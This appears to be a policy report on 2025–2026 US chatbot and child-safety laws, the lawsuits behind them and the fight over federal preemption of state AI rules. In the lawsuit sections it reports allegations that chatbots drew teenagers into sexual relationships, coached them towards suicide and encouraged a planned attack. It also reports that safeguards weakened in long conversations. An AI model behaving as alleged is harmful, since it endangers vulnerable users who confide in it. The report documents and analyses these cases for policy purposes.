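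Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law in July and again in September. He found that xAI had waited too long to claim an emergency. He accepted that the constitutional issues were complex, but wrote that the state was protecting the public from "undisputed harm". On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). The hold does not decide whether the law is constitutional.

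In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The White House has also pressured states in ways that fall outside the order's formal procedures. In early 2026, for example, it opposed a Utah bill that combined child protection with rules on catastrophic risk.

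Mock had argued that the order's short deadlines were meant to frighten state legislatures during their 2026 sessions, whatever the courts later decided. By June, however, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI rules despite the order. The number of rules passed does not show how many bills legislators weakened or never introduced because they feared losing federal money.

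## 2024 to 2026: laws on chatbots and minors

Many of the AI rules that states passed in 2026, despite the executive order, concerned chatbots and their younger users. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), produced for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By then, legislators had examples from two families' lawsuits, a leaked company document and a federal inquiry.

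### The cases that set the agenda

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented personalities. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's operator, Character Technologies, and Google, which had close business ties to the company. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and encouraged him in his last minutes.

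Most of the suits that followed made similar claims, which Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sorts into defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive marketing. These claims treat the chatbot mainly as a faulty product, which helps plaintiffs avoid Section 230 because a company is responsible for a dangerous design no matter who supplied the words. Character Technologies relied on free speech rather than Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

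Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Google and Character.AI settled Garcia's case in January 2026. They also settled with the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado. According to the blog post *98 Bills. 34 States. The AI Chatbot Crackdown Is Here* (2026), the companies disclosed no terms and admitted no liability. Garcia's case therefore produced a ruling that such claims can go forward, but no finding that a chatbot caused a death.

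Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him towards suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The January settlements did not involve OpenAI. When California's legislators named a bill after Adam in 2026, Senator Padilla's office presented the parents' disputed allegation as fact in its press release, *A Victory for Children*, writing that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

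In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. The document shows what Meta's staff had approved, but not how often its chatbots held such conversations.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and Google's parent, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect minors who use them. It used its power to study an industry, which does not require it to accuse anyone. The inquiry was still open at the end of July 2026, according to the EFF article *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

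State prosecutors moved faster. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* records that the attorneys general of California and Delaware put OpenAI "on notice" over ChatGPT's safety. In early 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, alleging that the app exposed children to sexual conduct and substance abuse. Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed mental health professional.

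The lawsuits were also extending beyond harm to children. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) described a wave of claims that chatbots had inspired violence. In one, a father alleged that Google's Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself.

Character.AI and Meta barred minors from their chatbot characters before most of the new laws took effect. Ambrose reports that by August 2026 Meta allowed teenagers to use its characters with a parent's approval, and that OpenAI was predicting users' ages and adjusting its models' behaviour accordingly. These changes will make it harder to isolate the laws' own effects.

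### California's two laws, a veto and a ballot measure

On 13 October 2025 California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, by the Democratic state senator Steve Padilla. It requires chatbot companies to look for signs of suicidal thinking in conversations and refer users to a crisis service. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, and take "reasonable measures" to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors. Governing magazine reported that the bill lost supporters as Padilla narrowed it. According to the news site CalMatters, a trade association for computer and internet companies moved from opposition to support, while Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Tech Oversight turned to a stricter bill.

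That bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, for example by encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it the same day, saying it might amount to a ban on minors using the products. His concern about the wording was reasonable, because a language model can produce almost any sentence if a user pushes it hard enough, so few companies could honestly say that harm was unforeseeable. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign.

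A governor can reject a child protection bill with little political damage by signing a milder one, as Newsom did on the day of the veto. He could then say, accurately, that he had acted to protect children.

Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with provisions like those of AB 1064. In December 2025 OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely copied SB 243, and on 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. As CalMatters described it, companies would have to estimate users' ages, apply protective settings to anyone who seemed to be under 18 and submit to independent audits. The measure would also ban advertising aimed at children, simulated romance with them, and chatbots that claim to be sentient. Common Sense gave up its proposal to keep minors away from chatbots capable of erotic conversation.

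Other child safety groups objected to the measure's contents and procedure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports a letter from two of them arguing that the measure defined "severe harms" so narrowly that it left out emotional distress. The legislature would also have needed a two-thirds vote to change the measure, which OpenAI had helped to write. Padilla made a similar complaint, although he called the merger a breakthrough.

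The sponsors appear to have abandoned the measure by mid-April 2026, when a business coalition wrote about it in the past tense. California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter to legislators, contrasted ballot proposals that "would have limited" the legislature's role with a new bill, which it called a step in the right direction but opposed unless amended.

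SB 1119, or Adam's Law, took up several of the measure's ideas. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and became law on 10 September 2026. Padilla wrote it with Assembly members Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1064. Table 4 compares it with SB 243, part of which it replaces.

| | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026, duties from July 2027) |
|---|---|---|
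| Who is covered | Users of companion chatbots, with extra duties towards known minors | Minors who use companion chatbots |
| Disclosure | The chatbot is artificial; known minors get a reminder every three hours | Reminders to minors |
| Crisis protocol | Detect suicidal talk and refer the user to a crisis service | Adds a warning to parents about imminent or known self-harm |
| Restricted outputs | Self-harm content; sexually explicit material for minors | Also romantic role play, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation |
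| Age assurance | None | An age signal from the device or app store |
| Parental controls | None | Protective defaults that only a parent can change |
| Session limits | Reminders to take a break | Time limits by default |
| Audits | None | Risk assessments before release and independent audits |
| Liability | Private lawsuits | Action by public prosecutors, and lawsuits by harmed children or their parents |

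*Table 4. California's two chatbot laws, from CalMatters and Senator Padilla's office.*

The age signal comes from a separate 2025 California law. A phone's operating system or app store sends each app the user's age bracket, so a chatbot company doesn't need to collect identity documents. The weak point is the age someone enters when setting up the phone, because the parents who helped their children lie to Facebook about their ages could do the same here.

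Legislators weakened SB 1119 before passing it. Successive CalMatters summaries (2026) show that an earlier draft imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. Drafts also allowed punitive damages and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits. The final law includes none of these. Padilla announced in a press release that auditors' findings would go to the attorney general, but the final summary states only that the attorney general may request a report "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Parents and researchers will not see the audits, the law's most detailed evidence on whether companies comply.

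### The laws of other states

Gluck and Fryc list 16 enacted chatbot laws. Five date from 2025: SB 243 and laws in Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. The other 11, plus SB 1119, which Newsom signed after they compiled the list, make at least 12 for 2026, or roughly one for every eight bills. The tracker leaves out laws that affect chatbots without naming them, so a broader definition would give a higher count.

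The most common type of law covers companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of 12 states, including the 2025 laws of California and New York. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is artificial and to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add duties towards minors, usually to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for longer use. Most of the ten apply those duties only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. The other two, New York's and Rhode Island's, protect all users alike.

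Connecticut's stricter law forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This test is close to the one in AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed.

Some states passed stricter rules on particular points. Oregon requires a further intervention, based on clinical best practice, when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number. Washington bars chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this duty according to the risk of sexual content.

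At least eight states have separate laws on chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to. Utah's requires testing to ensure that a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human therapist. Ambrose, who dislikes most chatbot bills, recommends this one as a model because it sets a standard a company can test against. Legislators in California and New York have also tried to restrict toys that contain companion chatbots, and Padilla proposed a four-year moratorium on selling them.

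Companies and courts have to work out much of what "reasonable measures" means. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 that list what the office would consider, including how well a company's safeguards work and how thoroughly it tests, monitors and repairs them. The office took comments until 26 October (Colorado Attorney General's Office, 2026). Tobey and his colleagues expect the final rules to influence other states, none of which has comparable guidance.

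### What Google and its allies wanted

A fair test of Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists has to name the beneficiary in advance, and Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* came close to doing so in March 2026. It examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that all resembled a new Oregon law but differed from it in the same three ways:

- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could exclude those of Google and Meta.
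- They limited lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone.
- They applied the duties towards minors only where the company had firm knowledge of a user's age. Arizona's covered only "an account holder who is a minor".

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that lobbyists were following a familiar method of supplying bill text and using other groups to show local support. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would think they had fixed the problem while minors were still unprotected.

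Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google works with legislators on one provision at a time and is "consistent on what they want to see". He also defended the knowledge standard, arguing that a company cannot confirm that someone is a minor without intruding on their privacy. In its policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google asks for a federal law requiring disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and a protocol for questions about self-harm, and banning game-like rewards. Most of the state laws already contain similar provisions.

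Similar wording in several states is weak evidence on its own, because advocates circulate model bills too, including two that appear later in this section. The fate of the three clauses is a better test. Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills, Nebraska passed a chatbot law under a different number, and Arizona's governor vetoed the bill there. Colorado and Georgia ended up requiring companies to estimate ages, which undercut the knowledge standard. Hawaii, where Google had asked for changes, became the only one of the 12 states with companion chatbot laws to have no exemption for business or narrow-purpose chatbots. The other states' exemptions, as Tobey and his colleagues describe them, cover customer service and limited features in video games, which makes them narrower than the exemption that worried Transformer's sources.

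The record therefore supports part of Yandle's theory. A large company backed child safety laws and won some of the details it wanted. But Yandle's bootleggers profit from the Sunday closing law itself, whereas Google seems to have wanted a mild law instead of a harsh one. The industry argued against age checks, even though they would probably have cost small rivals more than they cost Google. Google's conduct looks more like that of the broadcasters who decided in 1990 that they could accept limits on children's advertising.

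OpenAI's choices in California fit the same interpretation. Faced with a stricter ballot proposal, it copied SB 243 into a measure of its own, then accepted audits and age estimation in return for merging the two proposals. Some advocates told LAist that OpenAI compromised because it feared an Australian-style ban for under-16s.

### The bills in Congress

Three Senate bills represent the main choices open to Congress. The GUARD Act would keep minors off AI companions. The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, relies on parents to protect minors, while the SAFE KIDS Act relies on product design. Table 5 draws on summaries by supporters and opponents.

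| Bill | Minors' access | Users' ages | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No AI companions under 18 | Every user must prove their age; typing a birth date is not enough | A reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human; criminal liability for companies |
| CHATBOT Act | Under 13, only through a family account; from 13 to 17, with a parent's consent | No explicit age check, but duties depend on age | Tools for parents to set limits and read conversations; a federal study of effects on children |
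| SAFE KIDS Act | Allowed, without sexual content or encouragement of self-harm | Companies estimate ages and treat unverified users as children | Risk assessments before launch and every year; no advertising to children |

*Table 5. Three Senate bills on chatbots and minors, from Reason Foundation, EFF, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator Curtis's office.*

The descriptions of the GUARD Act come from Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, which opposes the act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) presents the family account as a way to give parents control. Senator Curtis's office (2026) published a summary of the SAFE KIDS Act in June that calls the act's approach "child safety by design".

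According to Gluck and Fryc's list, the CHATBOT Act had cleared committee, but none of the three bills had passed the Senate when they compiled it. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* mentions another Senate bill restricting chatbots for children, which advanced by 22 votes to 0. This was probably the GUARD Act, which went to the 22-member Judiciary Committee. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a broader package with milder chatbot provisions. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

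The committee vote was unanimous, but no statute has followed. Senators can support a child safety bill in committee without settling whether it should override state laws, a question that divides them far more.

### Evidence of harm, and of whether the safeguards work

Common Sense Media found that seven in ten American teenagers had tried companion chatbots. Brookings' *How should we approach chatbots’ mental health and privacy concerns* cites another survey, in which about 13.1 per cent of adolescents and young adults had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Neither figure measures harm. Some of those who sought advice may have had no one else to ask, since Ambrose notes that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals.

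The evidence of harm consists mainly of individual cases, and lawsuits tend to concern the worst. These cases show that a chatbot can hold a long and dangerous conversation with a child, and some complaints quote the transcripts. The cases do not establish how often this happens, or whether these young people would have come to harm anyway, since a teenager in despair may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Ambrose calls the effects of companion chatbots under-researched and wants Congress to fund studies.

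It is even less certain whether the required safeguards work, because only three of the 12 companion chatbot laws, those in New York, California and Hawaii, were in force by September 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027.

The two best-known cases give some early reasons to doubt that disclosure laws and crisis protocols will work. Setzer's chats on Character.AI carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up, which is roughly what disclosure laws require. Ambrose thinks warning labels and disclosures are mostly ineffective. According to OpenAI, Raine received more than 100 suggestions to seek help, which is roughly what a crisis protocol requires. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is a stronger argument for time limits, and for limits on what a chatbot remembers, than the addiction argument their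 supporters usually make.

Suicide risk can also be difficult to detect. In his last exchange with the chatbot, Setzer wrote about coming home to the character and did not mention suicide. A system that searches for explicit phrases would probably have missed the risk, but one that considered months of earlier messages might have caught it.

Two failures cannot show that referrals fail in general, because a teenager who sees a crisis number, calls it and recovers does not appear in a lawsuit. Oregon's requirement that companies do more when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts seems to address the problem in the Raine case better than a rule that a company can meet by repeating the same message.

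The laws themselves may produce better evidence. SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. That number could rise because more users were in distress or because detection had improved. The laws' staggered start dates are more promising, since researchers could compare states before and after each law took effect, as economists did with age checks on pornography sites. But that comparison would not work for a company that makes the same change nationwide.

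### The objections and the advocates' replies

The EFF's main objection is that rules for minors affect every user, because a company cannot treat children differently until it knows which users are children. It argues that the GUARD Act would require age checks on nearly every public chatbot, including customer service bots and search assistants, and would make adults give up their anonymity. The EFF expects the CHATBOT Act to have a similar effect, even though the act does not mention verification. A company could be liable if it had reason to believe a user was a minor, so it would protect itself by asking for an identity document or scanning faces.

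The CHATBOT Act also raises a conflict between parents and teenagers that earlier children's laws mostly avoided. COPPA gives parents a say over data collection up to the age of 12. This bill would require parental consent up to 17, and companies would have to offer a family account that includes a "full record of the conversations and activity" of the teenager. Mullin warns that hackers, litigants or a hostile relative could obtain such records. He notes that a 17-year-old needs no permission to borrow a library book or search Google.

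Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wants the law to put parents in charge, so she and the EFF disagree about part of the CHATBOT Act. She supports crisis referrals, disclosure of paid content and parental controls. She proposes replacing age checks with a "child flag" that a parent could switch on once for a device and that services with age-restricted content would have to obey. She opposes bans on minors, mandatory time limits and restrictions on flattery. She thinks a duty of care is so vague that companies would avoid lawsuits by blocking useful information about suicide, eating disorders and sexuality.

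The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, opposes relying on parents. EPPC's *Model Legislation* argues that a parent would have to find and close every route by which a child could reach an AI companion, which it calls "a near impossible task". Its model bill would bar minors from such products and make companies verify ages. The age signal in California's law partly addresses the EFF's concern about documents and resembles Ambrose's child flag, although California makes it compulsory. The signal does not address the complaint that one rule will cover families who disagree about what a 16-year-old should be allowed to do.

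Critics and advocates also disagree about which products the laws should cover. Ambrose wants legislators to separate companions, which companies design to simulate relationships, from general assistants such as ChatGPT. She praises a revised bill by Senator Jon Husted for creating tiers. The distinction would exempt many harmless products, but it would not have helped Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. A rule based on what a chatbot does in a conversation would cover his case, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether it applied.

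The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, written by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), avoids the question of age almost entirely. It treats chatbots as products and makes companies liable when their chatbots injure users, much as the makers of faulty airbags are. It protects adults as well, so no one has to prove their age to benefit. Its supporters include parents who have lost children, nurses, consumer groups and an AI safety organisation, the Alliance for Secure AI. EPIC complains that "weak and unproductive" chatbot proposals are circulating nationwide. Two Democrats introduced a bill of the same name in the House in July 2026.

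## 2026: child safety offered in exchange for preemption

In 2025 the people who wanted to block state AI laws exempted child safety from the moratorium shortly before the Senate voted, and President Trump exempted it from one section of his December order. In 2026 they began to offer federal child protections in exchange for preemption. The White House negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator whose change of mind had defeated the moratorium, over a package in which Congress would pass those protections and override some state AI laws.

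Supporters of preemption had failed twice in 2025. Both times they had offered few federal rules to replace those of the states, an approach that Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* called a "political nonstarter". They needed something to offer in exchange, and, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, child safety was the top technology priority of Republicans in both chambers.

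### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published four pages of recommendations for a federal AI law, asking Congress to override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. These included laws on how companies develop models, laws against using AI for things that are legal without it, and penalties for developers when someone else uses their model illegally. According to the law firm Proskauer, states would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers, prevent fraud, control zoning and govern their own use of AI.

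That was much the same exemption as in the December order, but the White House now also asked Congress for federal child protection. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* describes two main requests, for "commercially reasonable" age assurance that protects privacy and for features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm among minors. The White House also said Congress should avoid standards that could lead to "excessive litigation", a restriction that would limit what families could win in court. The requests did not cover catastrophic risk, algorithmic discrimination or mass job losses. Transformer thought the White House had chosen subjects that matter to Republican voters in order to split the loose coalition worried about AI.

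Blackburn had released her own draft two days earlier, a 291-page document she called "one federal rulebook for AI". Its approach to protecting minors and to AI copies of a person's voice or face was similar to the framework's, but the two differed sharply on liability. The White House wanted to shield developers from penalties for their users' crimes, while Blackburn wanted to repeal Section 230 and let people sue in some cases. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the White House version "230 on testosterone". Blackburn's draft would also have required frontier developers to report on their models and made it harder to train AI on copyrighted work.

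### A House draft with nothing on children

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It also offered federal rules in exchange for preemption, but those rules concerned catastrophic risk. The largest frontier developers would have to publish how they manage such risks and hire licensed auditors, and could be fined up to $1 million a day. In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

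The draft contained no protections for children. Obernolte's spokesperson said he intended to put those in separate legislation (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026). Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill does not distinguish this from preemption.

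The draft pleased neither party. A few colleagues supported Trahan, but a leading House Democrat undercut the plan within days, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, thought the draft's frontier rules were the best anyone had proposed in Congress, but he opposed it, arguing that the preemption clause made the whole bill "net-negative as written" (*Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock, 2026).

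### The Kids Online Safety Act and the June talks

Reports of Blackburn's deal with the White House appeared in the same month. Its main component was the Kids Online Safety Act, which she and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had first introduced in 2022. The act would place a duty of care on social media platforms, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent the design of their products from causing harms to minors such as eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety.

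The act's sponsors spent years looking for a larger bill to carry it. While Congress was still considering a general privacy law, IAPP's *Lame ducks and safe kids* judged that the best, "or perhaps only", path for a children's bill was to attach it to one that Congress had to pass. In 2024 the Senate passed the act in a package by 91 votes to 3, but it died in the House (Duball, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, 2026). House Republican leaders had worried about its effect on free speech. Critics of the duty of care fear that it would lead platforms to remove lawful material, and Ambrose has the same fear about chatbot companies.

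In 2026 Blackburn proposed passing preemption by packaging it with the act. The package would also include the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their voice and likeness, and the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores responsible for more age checks. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* suggested that the children's provisions could give preemption "a political vehicle that broader AI legislation has lacked".

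The White House invited the American Principles Project, the EPPC, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and a national organisation against rape to discuss the children's bills. It met separately with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Zweifel-Keegan's list of participants includes no civil rights group, trade union or organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, although preemption could have overridden state laws that such groups had helped to pass.

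Meta stopped opposing the act in mid-June. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, linked this to reports that the White House was combining the act with preemption and the app store bill, both of which Meta had lobbied for. Fight for the Future opposes the act, so it had reason to stress the connection. But Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists predicts this kind of alliance, and the clauses that benefit Meta are easy to identify. An app store bill, for example, moves the cost of checking ages from Meta to Apple and Google.

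The talks still went badly. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported on 24 June that factions in the White House disagreed about how much state law to override, and that children's safety groups, whom the deal was supposed to satisfy, were uncomfortable with overriding any. Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July but did not endorse the package. Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee, and Duball observed that as governor she might support the kind of state laws she was trying to limit.

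### Three state laws under three proposals

Applying each proposal to three state laws shows how much it would override. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires chatbot companies to protect minors. Colorado's SB 189 covers software that helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire. It replaced the state's stricter law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2026 and relies mainly on notices to the people affected. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. All three became law after the Senate rejected the moratorium, so the results for 2025 are hypothetical.

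The House's ten-year moratorium would have blocked all three laws. The Senate compromise might have saved Idaho's law through its qualified exemption for children's online safety, but Colorado's and California's laws had no such protection.

Blackburn's approach in June would have produced almost the opposite result. Her office called it subject-matter preemption, meaning that the package would displace state AI laws only where it covered the same subject. The package covered children, app stores and copies of people's voices and faces, but not hiring or catastrophic risk, so Colorado's and California's laws would have stood. Idaho's law would have been at risk if a court decided that federal rules on children's use of online services also covered chatbots. Blackburn promised no "blanket preemption" of AI or child safety laws, which left room for narrower preemption. *White House offers to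 trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) gave a different account of the deal, with a three-year block on state AI regulation that could have reached all three states' laws.

Which state laws the Great American AI Act would preempt depends on the word "development". The draft defines it as what a developer does to a model before release, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. California's law regulates these activities, so the Act would preempt it and impose similar federal duties instead. Bullock thinks the Act would almost certainly preempt Colorado's law too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* is more cautious, because many state laws mix duties on developers with duties on the businesses that use their products, and the draft preserves state rules on use.

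Idaho's law is the hardest of the three to classify. It regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, which happens after release. But no federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expects judges to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. He cites a case where the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state rule about a chatbot's replies could amount to a command about training.

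The company would have to show that training was the only realistic way to comply. A reminder that the chatbot is artificial can be added to the app without changing the model. A rule against sexual conversation with minors is a less clear case, because a company can filter the model's replies, but filters miss things that a change to the model might prevent.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | Blackburn's June approach | Great American AI Act draft |
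|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho: chatbots and minors | House text blocks it; Senate compromise exempts it unless the burden is "undue or disproportionate" | At risk if the package covers chatbots | Uncertain; duties that require changes to the model could fall |
| Colorado: automated decisions, including hiring | Blocked | Stands | Probably blocked, at least for developers |
| California: frontier safety | Blocked | Stands | Blocked and replaced by federal duties |

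*Table 6. Three state laws under three proposals, based on accounts by Biometric Update, Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum.*

The June draft would also have overridden part of a Texas law that bans developing AI with the intention of producing CSAM. This is probably the clearest case of wording that would accidentally remove a child protection law. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the clause when they introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves laws protecting minors and rules for businesses that use AI. Of the three state laws, only California's would clearly be overridden.

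### The case for the trade

A company that offers one chatbot nationwide has to follow every state's rules, and those rules differ. Supporters of preemption want a single national standard instead. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the act, warning of a "fifty-state patchwork". History partly supports this argument. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that differences between state laws are not usually reason enough for Congress to step in. The industry must also have a national market in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the value of local choice. The best time for Congress to act seems to be after conflicting laws have multiplied and before states have built lasting systems around them. Chatbots arguably met both conditions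 in 2026.

A federal duty of care would also protect children in states that have passed no protections of their own, and a deal backed by the president might have got the Kids Online Safety Act through the House, which had refused it in 2024. An unnamed conservative leader quoted in Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) had reservations about the preemption but called the package the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt against AI.

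Bullock makes a similar case about frontier AI. Federal agencies can write detailed rules and license auditors, whereas under Illinois's law AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who will be tempted to compete by being lenient. He thinks no state has the staff to run such a system well.

### The case against it

Opponents replied that the federal protections on offer were too weak to justify what states would lose. Carson said the June draft would turn a floor under state legislation "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said that a national standard should be at least as protective as the state laws it overrides. The Clean Air Act is an established alternative, under which the federal government sets a baseline and states may adopt stronger protections (Center for American Progress, 2025).

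A federal ceiling on AI regulation matters more if Congress is slow to raise it. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and Bullock fears that a three-year block on state laws could freeze the rules of 2026 while the models and their dangers change. The block would also cover laws that states have not yet thought of, which cannot be compared with what Congress offers in return.

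Many critics objected to bundling the subjects. Ash Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which wants preemption, told Congress to pass it separately, because pairing it with unfinished bills on children and digital copies "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each. The Daily Signal's *Don’t Let Big Tech Hold America’s Kids Hostage*, a conservative commentary published at the time of the defence bill, also wanted the subjects kept separate, but to stop companies from using popular children's bills to get preemption. It cited a poll for the Institute for Family Studies in which voters opposed adding preemption to the defence bill by three to one. The institute campaigns on children's technology, and the question was about one must-pass bill, so the poll is weak evidence of how voters would regard a trade that gave them something in return.

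The trade is easiest to defend when Congress regulates the same thing that it stops states from regulating. Bullock calls this one-to-one preemption and thinks that most critics of the June draft would have accepted it. Both of that month's proposals could have fallen short of that standard. The House draft might have removed state protections for children without replacing them. The broadest reported version of Blackburn's deal would have removed state rules on hiring and catastrophic risk in exchange for rules about children, leaving job applicants with less protection against biased algorithms.

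### What the House and the Senate committee approved

The bills that advanced in the summer did not include the trade. On 29 June the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill passed with eleven votes to spare. Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee had combined 12 measures into one and approved it in March without Democratic votes. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated a compromise that added privacy protections and, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports, allowed states to keep stricter laws.

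On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version of the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It was one of four bills on addictive design and chatbots that the committee advanced that day (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had said of the children's bill in June that "we don't need to tie it to bad AI policy" (Axios, *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026). Her support strongly suggests that the committee had left Blackburn's preemption out.

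| | House: KIDS Act | Senate committee's bills |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on platforms | "Reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" | A duty of care to prevent harm |
| Harms covered | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling, financial deception | Also eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety |
| State laws | A floor, so stricter state laws stand | Described by supporters as "balanced", leaving states able to protect children |
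| Chatbots | Parental controls | Separate legislation, apparently including the CHATBOT Act's family accounts |

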